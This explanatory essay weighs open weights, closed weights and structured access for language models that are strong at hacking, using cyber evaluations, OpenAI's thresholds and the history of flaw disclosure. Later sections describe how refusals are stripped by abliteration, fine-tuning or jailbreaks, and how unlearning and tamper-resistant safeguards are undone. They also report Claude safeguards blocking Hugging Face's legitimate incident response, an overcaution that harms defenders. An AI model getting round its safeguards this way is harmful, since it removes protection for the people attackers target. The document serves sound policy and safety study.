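# Open weights, closed weights and structured access for language models with strong offensive cyber capability

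## What open weights, closed weights and structured access are

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can publish the weights for download (open weights) or keep them and let others use the model only through a service (closed weights). Under structured access, a developer that keeps the weights also sets conditions on who can use the service and for what, logs their use, and can cut people off.

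The choice has become harder because some models are now good at breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model for long coding tasks that it had not trained specifically for security work. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and then limited public access to it. Happe, Cito and Wachter, who recount these events in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), propose that developers publish weights as a general practice, but keep models with offensive skill closed and give access only to users whose identity they have checked.

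### Finding flaws, exploiting them and fixing them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a computer system that somebody could exploit. This is the core of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definitions quoted in the guide from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of such flaws. For example, a program might set aside room for a name of 100 characters but never check the length. Finding the flaw means noticing the missing check. Exploiting it means writing a longer name whose extra characters land in memory where the computer will treat them as instructions, so that it runs the attacker's commands. Patching it means adding the check and releasing the corrected program, which every user must then install. A flaw that an attacker exploits before any fix exists is called a zero-day.

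In a penetration test, the owner of a network hires people to attack it and report how they got in. An automated scan only lists possible weaknesses, whereas penetration testers usually go on to exploit a real one. According to NIST's entry *penetration testing*, they often use the same tools and techniques as actual attackers, and most tests involve combining several flaws to gain more access than any single one would allow.

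A security tester differs from an attacker in having permission, but a model cannot tell from a request whether the user has it. Either could type "Check whether this server has the flaw and show that it works." People who maintain software also need to find its flaws. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, included 271 fixes in a single release thanks to Mythos, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for the same flaws.

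### Who holds the weights, and who may use the model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 expert contributors, describes seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their data and code. The list involves two questions that are useful to consider separately.

| Release option | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model, and on what conditions | Example |
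|---|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | The developer | Nobody outside | Flamingo (Google) |
| Structured access, ordinary form | The developer | Customers who accept the provider's rules | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Structured access, strict form (vetted access) | The developer | Selected users with a checked identity and purpose | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with suitable hardware, sometimes under a licence | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |

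A developer that keeps its weights closed must still decide who can use the model and how. It can keep the model private, offer it as a nearly public service, or choose something in between. Structured access is one kind of closed release. A developer that publishes the weights gives up control over who uses the model and how. A licence may set terms (Meta's Llama models come with restrictive ones, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source), but the developer cannot monitor what people do on their own machines or recall the copies.

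Engineers have tried to build something in between, such as weights that sit on the user's computer but work only with a secret key, or that stop working if altered. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) reviews several such methods and calls the approach an uphill struggle. For now, developers can mostly enforce conditions only on models they host.

Fully withholding a model is the benchmark for safety, though an imperfect one because thieves can steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. Open weights are the benchmark for usefulness because people can adapt the model to their own work, study its internals and keep sensitive data on their own devices. The case for structured access depends on how close it can come to both benchmarks at once.

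### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment in holding a model back. It released GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes during 2019, starting with 124 million parameters in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), gives fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media as the reasons for caution, but not hacking. Between releases, OpenAI studied the smaller models and watched online forums for misuse. It also let four outside research groups work with the larger models under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

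Monitoring of forums during GPT-2's nine-month staged release found people discussing misuse but little sign that they could carry it out, though state-backed groups would have been much harder to detect. The low level of visible misuse is equally consistent with staging having worked and with GPT-2 never having been much use to criminals. Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated the model and chose not to publish it, while students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that they could. By the end, OpenAI's team accepted that motivated actors could reproduce the result whatever OpenAI decided.

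Staged release also depends on the weights staying private until the developer publishes them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because users could modify the versions they downloaded and because size is a crude way to withhold a dangerous skill. A smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks. He starts from the observation that a model is both information (a file that people can copy and inspect) and a tool. A developer who tries to publish only the harmless part of the information will give users either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT,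 a chatbot prone to offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who found substitute code online had the complete chatbot, while everyone else could not use it.

Structured access lets people use a model without giving them the file that contains its weights. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. They can be technical, such as a filter on outputs, or procedural, such as having staff vet applicants. *Modification and reproduction controls* keep users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy, for instance by training a new model on its outputs (distillation).

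His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. OpenAI generally allowed keyword extraction and forbade spam, and its staff judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. OpenAI could change the rules later and could block customers who broke them.

Shevlane expected such interfaces to restore some of the benefits of open release. A provider could let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) after vetting their proposed changes. Outside scientists could submit an analysis tool, and the provider would run it on the weights and return the results. Much of this did not yet exist in 2022. Fine-tuning through an API has since become an ordinary product, and Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 as a model that offers it. But people who use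 a model through an interface still depend on the provider, who sees what they send and can refuse them access.

Critics also complain that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane replies that publishing weights lets each user use the model freely but gives nobody a say over how others use it. Sharing that power would take public regulation, or an independent body that decides who gets access to which model. This reply seems right, but it leaves much of the complaint unanswered, because until such a body exists, the developer decides who gets access.

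### The older dispute over publishing flaws

Security researchers had a version of this argument two decades earlier, about single flaws. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, argued against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting them. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) cited the past year's computer worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine), including Code Red and Nimda. All the worms he named used flaws for which somebody had published instructions, and some reused the published file names and code. He argued that the instructions did not help administrators, who can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. Vendors had shipped patches before the worms appeared, some as much as a year earlier, but few users had installed them. Culp took this as proof that publication does not frighten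 people into patching. It is equally evidence that defenders are slow to install available fixes.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, answered within weeks in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) that Microsoft was leading a drive to restrict information about flaws. Six years later, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), he made a fuller case for full disclosure, which means making the details of a flaw public. He recalled that before researchers did this, vendors ignored private reports or called the flaws theoretical, and sometimes threatened the finder with legal action. He argued that a flaw hurts the vendor's customers far more than the vendor, so bad publicity has to make the repair worth paying for. He also argued that secrecy protects nobody if attackers find the flaw on their own, which in his experience they were good at.

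Most of the industry settled on a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a patch, and the details are published afterwards. People used to call this responsible disclosure. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* prefers "coordinated", because vendors called finders irresponsible for publishing before a patch existed, and finders said the same of vendors who patched slowly. Announcing a flaw without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until one is available, and CERT/CC sees no optimal formula for avoiding that harm. Schneier accepted the compromise but said it works only as long as the finder can still threaten to publish.

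The timing carries over to language models, at least in part. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, Commey (2026) compares the vendor's head start with a period in which selected defenders have a language model before the public does. This early access gives the defenders an exclusive lead only if their protection is running before the public release and before attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere.

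Other parts of the analogy fail. Someone who writes an exploit for a particular flaw can withhold it until the vendor ships a patch. An agent that runs on a language model has no particular target, as Happe and colleagues point out, so there is no single vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. Schneier's condition also has no obvious counterpart, because when a developer restricts a model, no outsider can publish it if defenders act too slowly.

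### The proposal of Happe, Cito and Wachter

The three researchers favour open weights because they give defenders access and improve transparency. But they advise developers whose models have offensive capability to keep the weights closed, offer the model through structured access and run thorough know-your-customer checks, like the identity checks banks use. However a model is released, they want it to have safeguards and its developer to be open about its training data and ethical guidelines.

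Supporters of openness are largely concerned about who gets shut out. Many organisations cannot afford penetration testing, and a capable model could bring the price down. Gatekeepers are few and can refuse people unfairly. In May 2026, American companies had over 52 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, and Chinese companies had more than 35 percent. These figures exclude customers who go to a provider directly. Strict rules can also block defenders when they urgently need a model. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate with one of Anthropic's Opus models. The model's safeguards blocked the work, so the staff turned to an open-weight model.

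However, the authors think autonomous hacking agents favour attackers in the short term. Using such a tool takes far less training than it once did, and running an existing model costs little, whereas someone making biological weapons must first set up a laboratory. Users can also remove the safeguards from open weights. The authors therefore want proportionate restrictions on access at least until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist, although their recommendation includes no date or test for lifting the restrictions.

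One supporting argument, that most users only have the hardware to run small, less capable models locally, looks weak. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can also run downloaded weights on cloud accounts, so a shortage of hardware at home is not much of a barrier to a determined attacker.

The paper acknowledges that its ethical sources disagree. Value sensitive design, in which engineers build values such as accountability into a system from the start, favours constrained deployment, while the disclosure tradition in security favours open release. The paper does not aim to resolve this tension, and it acknowledges that providers' own abuse reports show users getting past the protections on closed models. Its proposal is a considered judgement by people who know the field, but it offers no measurement showing that checked access does better than publication.

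The scope of the exception to "open by default" also depends on what counts as offensive capability, for which they set no threshold. Mythos gained its hacking skill without specific training for it. If that is typical, the exception will eventually cover every leading model, and "open by default" will apply only to models that have fallen behind.

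## How a model is judged strongly offensive

Happe and colleagues do not define what counts as offensive capability, so anyone who adopts their proposal has to decide. Two models may both write working exploits, yet one may need an expert's guidance while the other needs only an instruction and a few hours. To classify a model, testers need a measure of what it can do, and someone must decide which kind of attacker to worry about and how much help is too much.

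### Tests of single skills

The easiest test to run is a multiple-choice quiz. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, cited a score of over 90 percent for the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on questions about offensive security. He conceded that such tests have limits. A model may answer questions about attacks correctly and still be unable to carry them out.

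In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on cyber tasks since 2023 and sorts its short tasks into four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a subset of 70 tasks, with 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

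Scores on such tasks have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison on AISI's advanced suite, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on expert tasks, Mythos 68.6, GPT-5.4 52.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6.

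AISI's short tasks can still identify weak models, but the best models now fail so few of them that the tasks no longer distinguish between strong models. AISI estimates that six tasks in its suite would each take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Both were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so this cap limits how long it can work.

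Single-task tests also don't measure whether a model can combine skills. The security company Irregular explains in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well at writing code or analysing a network but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but its observation seems to suggest that they overestimate it. A test that misses these failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

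### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker has to complete a chain of steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four subnets (sections with limited traffic between them). The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which the testers group into nine milestones. It involves exploring the network, stealing passwords or other credentials, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

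The model works through an agent scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results so that the model can choose the next one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard scaffold with a budget of up to 100 million tokens and the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers. No model can process that much text at once, so the scaffold condenses the history during the run.

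A long chain is hard even for a model that is good at each step. If a model had a 95 percent chance of completing each of the 32 steps and could never retry, it would finish only about 19 percent of its runs. Real agents can retry, so their success depends heavily on how well they recover from mistakes.

Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5, which finished in three of ten. With so few runs, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But the newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model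 can change the estimate of what leading models can do, even without a product launch.

These ranges have no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that a real company might have, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, argues that models have outgrown these simpler settings and that relevant tests now probably need people who can detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

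When a run fails, AISI cannot tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. If it lost track, a better scaffold might be enough for it to continue.

### Which attacker the test stands for

Three completions in ten attempts would be a good result for an attacker who can target many companies or retry unnoticed, though a poor one for an attacker with only one try. If the attempts were independent, five at that success rate would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

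Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to describe the attacker before they run the test. His taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill at using and altering AI models
- prior knowledge of the field, such as hacking
- organisational capacity, from a lone actor to an institution
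- operational infrastructure, such as computers and restricted systems
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time, from under a day to more than six months.

A complete profile gives a tier for every attribute. Testers can then match the number of attempts, the budget and the amount of human help to those tiers. For instance, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten runs would cost less than $1,000, so even an attacker in Zhang's lowest money tier could afford them.

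Developers rarely give this much detail. Zhang read the safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one by April 2026. Amazon describes its cyber attacker as moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Magic, a small AI company, imagines a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Anthropic's policy describes no cyber attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although they have the least ability to stop misuse after release.

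Zhang's taxonomy makes assumptions visible but doesn't establish which ones to use. A model that turns beginners into competent attackers may add little for a state agency, and one that speeds up experts may still be too hard for beginners to use. Both would count as strongly offensive under a broad definition, though they would help different people.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability, which OpenAI has applied publicly. Both concern severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore help with much ordinary crime without reaching either threshold.

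| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing limits on the scale of attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Safeguards against misuse before outside release, and security controls during development |
| Critical | Without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

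OpenAI allows the public release of a hosted model at the High level if it has safeguards. An open-weight model at that level could hardly meet OpenAI's conditions, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may test the model and give advice, but they don't make the decision.

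The wording leaves a lot to judgement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High cyber threshold vague and objected to the word "automating", because models might greatly strengthen human hackers well before they automate anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later described High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. That answers the objection but also lowers the threshold, since assisting is easier than automating.

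OpenAI has treated some of its models as High since February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for an unreleased model called Astra. On 1 September it placed Astra at Critical, the first of its models at that level, and then released it as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox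 (the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, gave a more mixed picture. The company set the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI did report successful attacks on the browser and the operating system, which it described as hardened. The two findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the targets differed. Readers also have to judge whether the browser and operating system in OpenAI's published examples amount to "many" critical systems.

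OpenAI had strong reasons for caution, and it is better to designate a model too early than too late. But OpenAI also judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, with access to the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to selected testers. The 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for Critical and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified one. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and decided for itself when they were good enough.

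Developers can also draw different conclusions from similar scores. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, while in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable results on several cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics took this as a sign that Anthropic was exaggerating. It could equally mean that OpenAI was more confident in its safeguards, or more willing to take the risk.

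### Absolute thresholds and marginal risk

High and Critical are mostly absolute thresholds, meaning that they depend on what a model can do, regardless of what else is available. The main alternative is marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made central to the debate. Zhang defines it as how much a model increases risk beyond that posed by what is already available. On this view, a powerful model may be safe to publish if attackers can already download an equally capable one.

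OpenAI used both kinds of comparison in August 2025, before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone can retrain published weights, so testing only the original model would not show what a criminal could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore retrained the model themselves to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag problems.

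The retrained model remained below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields. Zhang reports, though, that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

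That decision dates from 2025. When OpenAI wrote its framework in April of that year, it believed that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet cause severe harm through hacking. It has since treated one model as Critical, and AISI has found open-weight models only months behind closed ones. The method is still useful, but the 2025 result doesn't show how risky it would be to publish a leading model in late 2026. The open-weight models used for comparison have also changed, so a new release could add little to them and still be far more dangerous than gpt-oss was.

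The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases can add up. Suppose attackers using the best available open-weight model succeed 10 percent of the time, and developers may release any model that raises that rate by no more than five percentage points. Because each release would become part of the baseline for the next, ten releases in a row could each meet the rule and together raise the rate to 60 percent.

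Marginal risk is a sound basis for a single release decision. If attackers already have an equally good substitute, withholding a model protects nobody and denies its benefits to everyone else. Over many releases, however, the baseline can drift unnoticed, so developers can compare each model with what was available on a fixed date as well as with current alternatives. OpenAI does something like this for biology, where its High level compares a model's help to beginners with the tools available in 2021. Its High level for cyber refers only to "existing bottlenecks" and gives no date.

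A fixed baseline shows how far the total danger has risen, so a regulator worried about the total would need it. A developer deciding about one model needs the current baseline to see what releasing that model would change.

The baseline should include only substitutes that the attacker can actually use. A closed model whose provider refuses hacking requests and bans suspicious accounts is a poor substitute for weights on the attacker's own machine. Laboratories that assume different attackers will also reach different estimates of the added risk.

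OpenAI's framework contains its own marginal-risk clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition would constrain OpenAI very little if the other developer had published the weights, since almost any safeguard is more protective than one that users can remove.

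An absolute threshold is the natural way to decide which models to keep closed at first under the proposal by Happe and colleagues. The proposal lacks a test for when the restriction has stopped being useful, and marginal risk could provide one.

### Why the line is hard to hold

De Gregorio suggests controlling specific dangerous capabilities, such as reliably producing exploits for serious flaws, instead of whole models. This makes sense for deciding what to measure, but it is much harder to apply when building a model, because hacking skill comes largely from the same abilities as programming.

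The program in the previous section never checks the length of a name. Someone who wants to fix it has to read the code and trace how it handles the name, just as an attacker does, and may well enter an overlong name to confirm that the program crashes. Turning the crash into a working exploit takes more programming and testing.

The evidence fits this account. Mythos had no specific training for security work, and OpenAI saw Astra advance in coding and cybersecurity together. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The figure for general software tasks, based on results from the research organisation METR, was 4.2 months. One would expect similar rates if a general skill were driving both, though they don't prove a common cause.

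Some offensive skills have improved more than others. On Irregular's short tasks, Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evading detection, the two scored 52 and 51 percent. Stealth may depend less on programming than exploitation does, though one comparison of two models is weak evidence.

A model can also become strongly offensive after its release, without any change to its weights, if it is given more tokens or a better scaffold. GPT-5.5 failed to solve one of AISI's six longest tasks reliably under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. On The Last Ones, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI also uses a simple scaffold and acknowledges that stronger ones would get better results from the same models. A better scaffold might keep clearer notes, split the work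 among several copies of the model or check each result before moving on. Anyone can write one, and the model's developer may not know that it exists.

OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It aims to test with the best scaffolds available, to include retraining in the tests if it plans to publish the weights, and to reassess as techniques improve. If a reassessment finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than earlier tests showed, the developer can tighten the conditions of use. Once the weights are published, it can only issue a warning, so a threshold for open release needs a safety margin for scaffolds that do not exist yet. OpenAI's framework commits the company to account for this uncertainty but does not specify how large the margin should be.

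## What publishing the weights removes, and what can be taken out first

A hosted model's weights include trained refusals, which make the model decline harmful requests, and the service that runs the weights adds filters, logs and account checks. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter the refusals and run the model without the service's safeguards.

| Safeguard | On a model that the developer hosts | On a downloaded copy |
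|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines requests that it has learned to treat as harmful | They work by default, but the holder can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs check prompts and answers and block some of them | Absent, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Monitoring | The provider logs use and looks for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
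| Account bans | The provider cuts off a customer | There is no account to close |
| Updates | The provider replaces the model for everyone at once | Each user can install the new version or keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | The developer can delete its own download page but not other people's copies |

Monitoring is important partly because a provider can use it to improve its other safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes people who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

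Some control returns when people run open weights on somebody else's hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rely on a company that hosts the model, which can filter and log requests and ban users like any other provider. But an attacker can pick a host that does none of this, or rent machines and run the model on them, in which case the firm renting them out does not normally see the prompts.

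Updates have a similar weakness. A developer that learns of a way around a published model's refusals can release a corrected version, and honest users may well install it, but attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

### How refusals come off

Developers add refusals late in training, mostly by giving the model examples of requests to decline. This changes whether the model answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Someone who holds the weights can train the model a little further so that it stops declining, or can suppress the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. The second method is called abliteration. The edited model answers harmful and harmless requests alike and keeps most of its other abilities.

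Removing a model's refusals, known as abliteration, takes little money or expertise, and people share the resulting models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss within months of its release in August 2025. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". Many are presumably variants of the same few originals, so the total is a poor guide to how many people use them. But Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

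Refusals are therefore only a minor obstacle to a determined attacker. They may still deter a casual user who tries the standard version of a model and gives up when it refuses. This probably prevents some harm, though it is hard to say how much. But once one skilled person removes the refusals and shares the modified model, casual users can find it with a web search.

Default refusals should matter even less for hacking than for other kinds of misuse. Anyone who wants a model to attack a network already has to set up a scaffold and give it tools, and downloading a version without the refusals adds little to that work. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". This seems too strong for someone casually asking questions in an app, but about right for anyone who can run a hacking agent.

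Users can also get past refusals without changing the weights, by writing prompts that mislead the model (a jailbreak). In a week-long exercise, Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced dangerous material on weapons and cyberattacks. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, but the provider can notice repeated attempts, block the jailbreak and ban the account. An attacker with a local copy can make unlimited attempts unobserved, and a jailbreak that works once will keep working.

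### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as their developers published them

Removing refusals matters only if the model has them. In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. It was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in capability. The Next Web concluded that open-weight models had nearly matched the best closed ones in capability but remained far behind in safety.

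Anthropic's models have erred in the opposite direction. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Fable misclassified the company's reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) as an attempt to write an exploit. A safety evaluation therefore needs to measure how often a model refuses legitimate work as well as how often it refuses harmful requests. Neither measure is enough alone, since a model that refuses nothing would never turn away legitimate work.

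Refusal test results also depend on how testers access the model. Tests through a developer's hosted service measure the weights together with any filter the service applies, while tests of the official weights run elsewhere measure only the trained refusals. Neither test covers weights that someone has altered.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the provider's filter active, and tested the official weights on another company's servers without that filter. The model's step-by-step reasoning was on in the first test but off in the second, so any difference in refusals could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

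The distinction matters less than usual for GLM-5.2's refusals, because the model already attempts every task and removing refusals would add nothing. It still matters for the model's skill, because someone could retrain the weights on hacking exercises and get a more capable model than the one SaferAI tested.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AISI and similarly reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary tests. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber capability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

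The models' trained refusals hardly worked against hacking requests, so Z.ai and Moonshot lost little protection from them by publishing these weights. They did lose the ability to monitor users, ban them and correct the model later.

### Removing the skill itself

If refusals fail because the model still has the skill, a developer could try to publish a model that lacks it. Such a capability-reduced release would make the choice between open and closed weights much easier, because the public would get a good general model and an attacker who stripped its refusals would gain nothing useful. Researchers have worked on three methods for producing such a model.

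**Data filtering** happens before or during training. The developer uses software to remove documents on the unwanted subject from its usual training text, so the model is never trained on that subject. The developer must choose in advance what to leave out, and correcting a mistake can mean repeating an expensive training run.

**Unlearning** starts from a finished model and two sets of text, one on the subject to forget and one on everything to keep. Further training makes the model perform badly on the first set while holding its performance steady on the second. This takes far less compute than training a new model, but it may suppress the knowledge without removing it.

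**Tamper-resistant training** also starts from a finished model. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, checks how much of the skill comes back, and adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. The resulting model is meant to lack the skill and resist retraining.

All three need the same test, in which researchers retrain the reduced model on the missing subject and record how much training restores the skill. They usually count training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.

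In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of training. Needing so little training suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

The record of tamper-resistant training is more disputed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of retraining steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then re-examined such claims and found that small changes to the retraining set-up could defeat the protection. A developer can simulate only some of the many set-ups an attacker is free to try. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that both methods have been criticised, either for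 weakening useful abilities or for being easy to get around, but they consider it far too early to give up on them.

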